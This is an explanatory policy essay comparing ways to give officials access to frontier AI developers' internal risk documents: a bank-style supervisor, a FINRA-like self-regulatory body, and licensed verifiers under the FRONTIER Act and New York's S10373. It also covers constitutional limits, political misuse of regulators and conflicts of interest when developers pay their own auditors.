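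Two Wharton School professors compared AI oversight to bank supervision in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2026. This account of their argument comes from *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post that quotes their article. They argued that banks are "too complex to govern through legislated rules alone", and can tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. They proposed a similar supervisor for the most advanced AI developers. Industry fees could fund it, and the president could remove its Senate-confirmed leaders, but its expert staff should be insulated from daily political pressure.

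### Regulating the company instead of the model

Bank examiners supervise a whole bank, whereas most AI rules apply to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should supervise frontier AI developers as whole companies too. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and they think AI developers are similar. Drugs, by contrast, seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve each one separately.

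A rule about models would not cover several of their examples. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish an internal check on its executives. It might use a model to trade on financial markets, where the danger also depends on the people and software around the model. Two models that are each fairly safe might be dangerous together. An official could learn about most of these only from the company's records and staff.

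As an illustration, they would regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. This would cover well-funded laboratories that California's revenue threshold exempts because they have few sales. It would also avoid giving companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, which they would have if regulation applied only after they found one.

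They also consider two weaknesses. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. They accept the second, which is more serious, and have no good answer to it. If dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, supervising a few large companies would not be enough.

Their paper supports supervising companies but does not endorse bank-style access. It lists options ranging from simple disclosure to inspection as intensive as a nuclear plant's, without choosing among them. Ball co-wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan before joining the White House's science office, and the two say they may disagree with each other about the details.

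### What banks have that AI developers do not

Bank supervisors have legal and financial tools that an AI regulator would lack. Most of these tools help supervisors change what a bank does and have little to do with reading its papers.

| Feature of banking | How it helps supervisors | Needed to read papers? | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risks | Gives them a number that can trigger intervention | No | None agreed |
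| Insured deposits | Justify public oversight, and the insurer can threaten to withdraw cover | No | None |
| Charter, or licence to operate | Lets them threaten the whole business | No, but a company must face some penalty for refusing | None in the US, though the EU can restrict sales |
| Long-established risk measures | Help them interpret documents and compare banks | Not to obtain papers, but helpful in judging them | Tests that developers often have to replace |

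In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, makes the sharpest criticism of the analogy, pointing out that banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models for anyone to use.

A legislature could create some of the missing leverage. Wills would forbid companies to train a model with more than a set amount of computation unless they submit to supervision, which amounts to requiring a licence. A company could still leave, but it would have to move researchers and find computing power elsewhere, and the country it left could make supervision a condition of selling in its market. The EU already regulates companies based in California this way. A condition on sales would not help with a developer that moved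 abroad and kept its model for its own use.

Koonin's broader point, that no national supervisor can see what developers in other countries are doing, is harder to answer. He would still require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body in confidence. He also sees merit in letting that body require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. Koonin, a leading sceptic of AI regulation, therefore accepts much of what Wills wants, as long as nobody mistakes it for control of AI worldwide.

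The reason for supervising banks may also differ from the reason for supervising AI developers. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as a way for public and private actors to manage financial risk together, in which the government cannot give up control of the residual risk. When a bank fails, the state can limit the damage with deposit insurance and central bank lending, but it has nothing comparable for a model that helps someone release a pathogen. Early information is therefore more valuable in AI, but officials cannot rely on a rescue if they misjudge it.

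Access may be of little use if officials cannot act on what they learn. Bank examiners can halt an activity, limit growth or force out managers. In a CNBC interview summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, questions what Anthropic's embedded evaluators are there to do without such powers.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, agrees that testers have no veto but says they can document a risk the developer missed, so that the company has to make an informed decision. An official who has read the risk team's memo, and has told the chief executive so in writing, has the same effect even without the power to halt the model, because managers can no longer claim that they did not know about the risk.

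*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes eventually giving an outside supervisor authority to stop an AI system, but would treat that authority as unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. A developer may have a switch that works but nobody willing to order its use.

### Secrets, privilege and candour

A regulator that collects developers' secrets becomes a target for spies. In April 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had got into its email system and reached sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon then sent the agency less information electronically. An AI regulator would attract more capable attackers, since foreign governments want the technology itself.

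Supervisors can limit this danger because they don't need the most valuable secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, but an official checking whether managers acted on a memo doesn't need the weights and rarely needs the training methods. The remaining papers would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, particularly a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Officials can read such papers at the company, though their agency will then have fewer records to consult when its staff leave.

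Federal law lets banks show supervisors their lawyers' advice without losing the legal privilege to withhold it from people suing them. That protection covers only disclosures to banking and similar financial regulators, so disclosures to an AI agency would need separate protection. A state could not fully provide that protection, because federal courts apply federal privilege law to claims under federal statutes.

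A legislature could instead exclude privileged papers, as Britain does for its financial regulators. A company might then copy its lawyers into any memo it wanted to withhold and claim that the memo was legal advice. US courts do not automatically accept such claims, and privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so an official could still ask the risk team what its tests had found. That would be enough for most purposes. The loss of privilege is therefore a poor reason to refuse access, though the law would need careful drafting to address it.

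Risk staff may put less in writing if they expect officials to read it. They have less freedom to do this than directors, whose minutes can note that a discussion took place but omit its substance. Dozens of people may work on one model's safety tests, and they need written records to coordinate. The test results also exist as data, regardless of what staff write about them. However, staff can still leave out their interpretation of the results, which is the most useful part of the memo.

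Whether staff stay frank under supervision depends on how officials respond to bad news. If every frank warning leads to a delay, managers will discourage frank warnings. An AI supervisor could be more lenient about weaknesses that a company finds itself, as US bank examiners now are. To protect individuals, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who challenged an important decision but show the names only to the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without publicity.

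### Expertise, false assurance and growing scope

Few people understand frontier models, and developers can pay them far more than governments usually do. Wills suggests that agencies can offer the chance to do public service and real decision-making power instead. That will attract some people, but agencies will still be competing with developers for them.

More money would help regulators hire staff, and the sums are small for this industry. At an assumed cost of $500,000 a person, a team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would start regulating. The OCC is already funded by fees from banks and sets its pay outside the normal federal scale. The harder problem is that regulators may be unable to hire 200 qualified people at any salary without depleting the companies' own safety teams.

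Hill warns of a different danger, that AI companies may want someone to examine their internal workings and reassure the public that all is well. A supervisor could give that reassurance as easily as a private evaluator, and its official status would make it more convincing. The reassurance could still be wrong, since Silicon Valley Bank failed while under supervision.

Banks may not advertise good examination ratings, and the same rule would stop an AI developer from presenting an inspection as an endorsement. But confidentiality also hides bad results, so the public would need an independent way to judge the supervisor, such as regularly published figures on warnings issued and resolved.

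Supervisors may also take on more and more subjects. Wills worries that this would increase the burden on companies and distract officials from the most serious risks. American banks made much the same complaint before regulators narrowed their examinations in 2025 and 2026. An agency that starts by examining biological weapons risks could soon be asked to look into bias, copyright and children's use of chatbots. These subjects matter, but looking into them does not require access to a developer's most sensitive papers.

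A narrow remit would prevent some of this, but it could also give companies an excuse to withhold papers, as the EU's AI Act may. A better arrangement would let officials request any paper that might bear on catastrophic risk, but order changes only to address that risk.

### What sceptics of regulation say

Ben Lorica, a data scientist who writes about AI, says he thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he prefers to "use existing laws to govern AI applications within specific sectors and industries". He finds it more practical to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. A supervisor would have the same difficulty, because it could see that a company had ignored its own criteria but would have much less evidence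 for judging whether those criteria were right.

*Experts Everywhere* objects to government by experts. It calls AI software "too important, too critical to national security, to share with apparatchiks of government", citing Chinese espionage and leaks by officials. It also blames regulators for missing obvious mistakes at failed banks. The leaks and the failures are real, but AI companies also get hacked and make mistakes. The choice is whether only the company can read its internal risk warnings or an official can read them too.

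In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called this regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He worries that large companies will use the rules to keep out competitors. He also accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

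Hill also thinks that continuous supervision favours firms large enough to afford it. A high spending threshold would spare start-ups, but a company approaching it would have a reason to stay small or sell to a larger rival. Amodei has replied that people in Silicon Valley tend to see all regulation as capture, that others see it as a restraint on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. His company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine it closely, but does not show that it is wrong.

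Koonin mainly fears that regulation will slow Western developers while others continue, which he calls "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". This is a good argument against long mandatory delays, but a weaker one against reading documents, which takes some staff time without stopping anyone's work. He also warns that even record-keeping can become "compliance theater" if officials design it badly.

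### Limits in the US Constitution

The Constitution is a greater obstacle to surprise inspections than to requests for papers. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has long let agencies demand business records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand reasonably definite and the records relevant. The Court said an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A standing right to see risk assessments could probably meet this test.

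US officials usually need consent or a warrant to enter a building. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspectors, though it let them obtain warrants under a general inspection plan, without evidence against the particular company. The court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard.

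A developer would therefore have a strong argument against warrantless inspections. In *Patel*, the court struck down a city law that let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment. An AI law could address this problem by giving developers a few days to object to a judge. The delay would matter little when a supervisor wants last quarter's board papers, but a supervisor who suspects that somebody is deleting records would need an emergency procedure.

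The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Developers might bring a similar challenge if a state ordered them to write opinions about controversial risks. A regulator's right to read papers a company has already written is easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to write a statement for the government. Bank-style access may therefore be safer from First Amendment challenges than the written summaries that states now require.

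A company cannot refuse to hand over its records on the grounds that they would incriminate it, but an employee being interviewed can decline to answer questions that might expose them to prosecution. This would seldom matter in routine conversations with risk staff, but it could matter a great deal after a serious accident, when their answers would be most valuable.

### Political misuse

The most serious objection to a powerful supervisor is about who would control it. In June 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Amazon had taken its concerns about Fable to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Axios's sources said the process was improvised, with no clear framework.

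The controls extended even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, and it lifted the controls about three weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the danger that they would reach the wrong users, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

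The officials may have had a sound reason to act, but outsiders cannot tell because they have seen neither the order nor the evidence for it. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

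The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more troubling because it began as a policy disagreement. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Judges have disagreed about whether this was misuse. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

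These events can support either side. The government restricted Anthropic without having any supervisory access, so withholding access did not protect the company. A technical agency that already knew the models could have checked Amazon's report before anyone issued an order. But an administration in a dispute with a company would gain from reading the company's board papers, which might reveal its negotiating position, its legal strategy or which executives opposed the government.

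An independent agency would be one protection, but it is now hard to create. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that after *Trump v. Slaughter* every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Under each proposal for a federal AI regulator, Gadinis argues, a president could dismiss the official in charge. The Wharton professors' plan to insulate the expert staff would help only if the staff's superiors respected it. A president could not dismiss a state supervisor, but a governor can also have a grudge against a company.

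### Designing the access

Legislators can answer many of these objections in the details of the law. The law could keep the most sensitive papers on secure computers at the company and let officials take away notes that leave out technical secrets. It should also stop the company from tracking which pages officials open, since managers could otherwise work out what worried the officials. The EU already lets its officials have logging switched off when they test a model.

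Congress could extend the banks' privilege rule to AI developers. The rule should also cover transfers between agencies, or the first transfer could end the protection. The statute should set the agency's fees by formula, so that officials have no reason to please the companies that pay them and politicians can't cut the agency's funding after an unwelcome finding.

The best protection against political misuse is to limit what the supervisor can pass to other officials. The law could prohibit any use of the papers in government purchasing, tax, immigration or trade disputes, and require the agency to record every transfer for an inspector general to review. The company should be able to sue over a breach. It might already have a claim under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that the government can owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised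 to keep confidential. These measures would not stop a determined president, but officials who broke the rules would leave evidence and risk a lawsuit.

A supervisor who wants to halt a model should have to give the company written reasons tied to catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the order could take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under this rule, the government could still have acted against Fable within 90 minutes, but it would have had to defend its evidence in court before the three weeks were over.

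Strict secrecy could also prevent a supervisor from warning one developer about a danger found at another. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins in July 2026 only after OpenAI had announced break-ins of its own. A supervisor who had read OpenAI's security alerts in June could have asked every developer whether its test environments were sealed, without saying why. Bank examiners do this in horizontal examinations, and the law should expressly allow AI supervisors to do the same.

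## Could a self-regulatory body or licensed auditors hold the access instead?

Either could hold the access, but both would need the government. A self-regulatory body needs a law that forces developers to join, and a private auditor needs somebody to act on what it finds. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would give licensed auditors access to the papers and staff of the largest developers, and would let federal officials read the auditors' full reports.

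### How FINRA obtains papers and testimony

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes violations under SEC supervision. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join.

FINRA relies on its Rule 8210 because it has no subpoena power. The rule binds firms and the people who work for them as a condition of membership. It lets FINRA's staff inspect and copy a firm's records and make its people testify under oath. The request must relate to an investigation, complaint, examination or proceeding, but a routine examination is enough, so the staff don't need to suspect wrongdoing. A person who ignores a request faces suspension and, after three months, an automatic bar from the industry.

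FINRA's power to compel interviews is in one respect stronger than a government's. US courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body, so the constitutional right against self-incrimination does not apply to its interviews. A broker who stays silent for fear of prosecution can lose the right to work as a broker. But FINRA cannot compel answers from outsiders, such as a firm's customers or suppliers. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court also ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

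FINRA has also failed to use information it had. In 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA and its predecessor had received warnings from at least five sources about the financier Allen Stanford's fraudulent certificates of deposit, years before the scheme collapsed.

### A FINRA for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for copying this model. Thomas first suggested it in April 2026. By July, Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published their own versions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC.

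Under Thomas's plan, any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the body's rules, though foreign companies would have no vote on them. Examiners would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Unlike the three state laws, the plan would require a model to pass safety tests before a developer deployed it, even if only the developer's own staff would use it.

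Thomas does not explain how examiners would compel a developer to hand over a document. The obvious method would be to copy FINRA's Rule 8210, which requires brokers to provide records and testimony. But FINRA can enforce that rule because a broker it expels cannot legally do business. For expulsion to be as serious a threat to AI developers, Congress would have to forbid non-members to develop frontier models. Thomas also suggests that the safety officers who sign off on evaluations could be required to hold a personal licence from the body. That would give them a strong reason to answer its questions, but an engineer without a licence would have less to lose by refusing.

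The plan's main attraction is that a private body can pay for expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. He would fund the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, so that no developer could threaten to cut its funding. He admits that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom over pay and hiring, but says it never has.

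He also thinks a private board would be harder for a president to control, now that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. Each new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and only the board could remove a member.

The body's independence would be limited, because a government agency would approve its rules and budget, could veto board candidates and could punish developers directly. The agency would need much of this power because courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government approval. If Congress moved the body further from the president's control, a developer could challenge it in court more easily.

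The small number of developers is another problem, because five or ten companies that face the same examiners every year could decide that lenient examinations suit them all. Thomas may be right that each company will instead want its rivals examined closely, since any given rule will cost some companies more than others.

### Licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act

The other proposal relies on private auditors licensed by the government. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. CAISI would set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and could suspend or revoke a licence.

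According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large frontier developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the law's enactment and undergo a review every six months. The verifier would check whether the developer had complied with the law and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The second task matters because a developer can comply fully with a weak safety framework. Verifiers would have access to unredacted material, and CAISI could order extra audits, for example after a critical safety incident. If new information cast doubt on an earlier finding that risks were under control, the verifier might have to send a supplemental report.

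CAISI would review the results and could refer cases to the US Attorney General. But another clause barred governments from using information a company gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. A developer might have used that clause to challenge a case built on papers it had supplied.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but found a gap in its enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer that failed to hire a verifier or withheld records. It was unclear what would happen to a developer that cooperated fully, learned that its safeguards were inadequate and did nothing.

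### Where the draft stands now

The draft itself never became a bill. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records no action after the House referred the bill to two committees that day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

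The new bill is stricter than the draft in several ways, though its verifiers would cover fewer companies. The table compares both with a New York bill, S10373.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | New York S10373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The state's AI office, DIGIT, with a licence compulsory from 2029 |
| Who must hire one | Large frontier developers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Large frontier developers |
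| Frequency | Every six months | At least every six months | Every year |
| Judges whether safeguards are adequate | Yes | Yes | No, only whether the developer follows its own framework |
| Access | Unredacted material and other necessary information | Unredacted material, records, staff and systems | Unredacted documents, filings with the state and other necessary material |
| Extra audits on the government's order | Yes | Yes | No |
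| What officials receive | Results, which CAISI reviews | The full report when the developer gets it, and supporting material on request | The full report on request |

Smaller developers, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue, would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. For the largest developers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) expressly extends the verifier's work to internal use. The verifier would have access to staff, so it could ask whoever wrote the risk team's memo what they meant, which an auditor in Illinois may have no right to do.

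Suppose the verifier read that memo on 20 May and decided the same day that its last report, which had found the safeguards adequate, was no longer valid. It would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials would know by 27 May, about a month before the earliest state summary in the previous example. The public might not find out, because only the regular reports have to be published.

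The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they have no settled method for this comparison, and many people would want an elected government to make that judgment.

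Under the bill, a developer would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules might require it in some circumstances. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its internal use.

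According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another improvised order like the one against Anthropic's Fable model, at least if officials cited such a risk as the reason. Bullock's objection to the draft still largely applies to serious weaknesses that fall short of an emergency.

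### New York's bill and Virginia's study

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373 in May 2026 to add yearly verification to the RAISE Act. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, which reproduces the bill, lists it in a Senate committee and a companion bill in an Assembly committee. Both bills will lapse at the end of the year unless they pass.

Under the bill, a verifier could check the confidential summaries, which nobody can check now. The verifier would see everything the developer had sent to the state and would report whether any statement about catastrophic risk, public or private, was inconsistent with its own findings. If the risk team had warned of weak safeguards and the summary mentioned only "identified improvements", the verifier could compare the two. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful. The verifier would publish its own summary of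 its report within 60 days, so the developer could not choose which findings to emphasise.

Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed verifiers, but the law enacted in 2026 only requires a legislative commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### When the developer pays the auditor

Under all three verification bills, the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete for clients by being lenient. The problem would be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so a verifier that lost one of them might lose a third of its income.

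There is good experimental evidence that auditors misreport when the firms they audit pay them, and that changing who pays helps. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Repeat checks would be harder for AI safeguards, which have no physical emissions to measure, but random assignment and central payment would work the same way.

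None of the bills goes that far. S10373 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits forbid payment that depends on the result, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer to win next year's contract. New York's office could also temporarily bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at a developer. Bullock has more confidence in federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, and thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run such a system.

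The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would punish leniency, but it would also give verifiers a reason to list every conceivable fault, as bank examiners have sometimes done. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but it would make losing the licence the main penalty for a careless verifier. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

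### Comparing the three

| | Government supervisor | Body modelled on FINRA | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Could demand papers and testimony and order changes, if a statute allowed it | Membership rules, with a government agency behind them | A right to papers and staff, but only recommendations |
| Expertise | Limited by government pay | Could match much of the industry's pay | Varies by firm, and specialists can do part of the work |
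| Who pays | Taxpayers or industry fees | A levy on computing providers | The developer |
| Independence | No financial tie to developers, but exposed to political pressure | Mostly independent board, but few member companies | Licence and conflict rules, but the developer chooses |
| What the government sees | Whatever it requests | Whatever the supervising agency obtains from the body or the developer | Under the FRONTIER Act, the full report and supporting material |
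| What the public sees | Very little, if it follows banking | Undecided, though FINRA publishes punishments and not examination reports | A redacted report or a summary |

Of the three, only a government supervisor could read a warning and order a remedy on its own authority. It also answers, at least indirectly, to voters, who would bear the consequences of a catastrophe. But such an agency would find it hard to hire. The June draft, for example, capped the pay of CAISI's experts at the vice president's salary, far below Thomas's figure of $1 million.

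While nobody knows how best to measure AI risk, several verifiers could try different methods, whereas a single regulator might choose a flawed test and apply it to every developer. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market in verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI also praised the bill's auditing provisions, but wanted further improvements to the text. However, competition improves verification only if developers, unlike the Gujarat factories, want rigorous verifiers.

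### Auditors who must report to a supervisor

A supervisor, a self-regulatory body and verifiers can also work together. The self-regulatory body could assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from its levy, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. If verifiers had a duty to report anything serious to the supervisor, it could leave most of the reading to them and step in when they did.

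Bank auditors in the EU already have a duty to report serious problems to the supervisor. Legislators introduced it after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991 amid widespread fraud. Under Article 63 of Directive 2013/36/EU, a bank's auditor must promptly tell the supervisor about anything that could amount to a material breach of banking law, threaten the bank's ability to keep operating or lead the auditor to refuse to certify the accounts. Reporting in good faith does not breach any duty of confidentiality to the bank. Britain has a similar rule.

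The duty has not always been enough. In 2011 a House of Lords committee found that bank auditors and regulators had met far too rarely before the financial crisis, and called this a dereliction of duty by both. An auditor may hesitate to make a formal report that could destroy a client, but might mention the same worry at a regular private meeting.

The FRONTIER Act would set a lower threshold for reporting than the European rule, because a verifier would have to file a supplemental report as soon as it no longer believed its earlier approval was right. New York's S10373 has no equivalent. A verifier that caught a developer misleading the state would record this in a report that the developer keeps, and officials would see the full version only if they asked. The legislature could fix that by requiring the verifier to send DIGIT any such finding within a few days.

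Staff may speak less freely to a verifier who has to pass on what they say. Requiring verifiers to report only serious findings would reduce this risk, since most conversations would never reach the government. The supervisor would still need some experts of its own to understand the reports and to notice when a verifier had failed to send one it should have.
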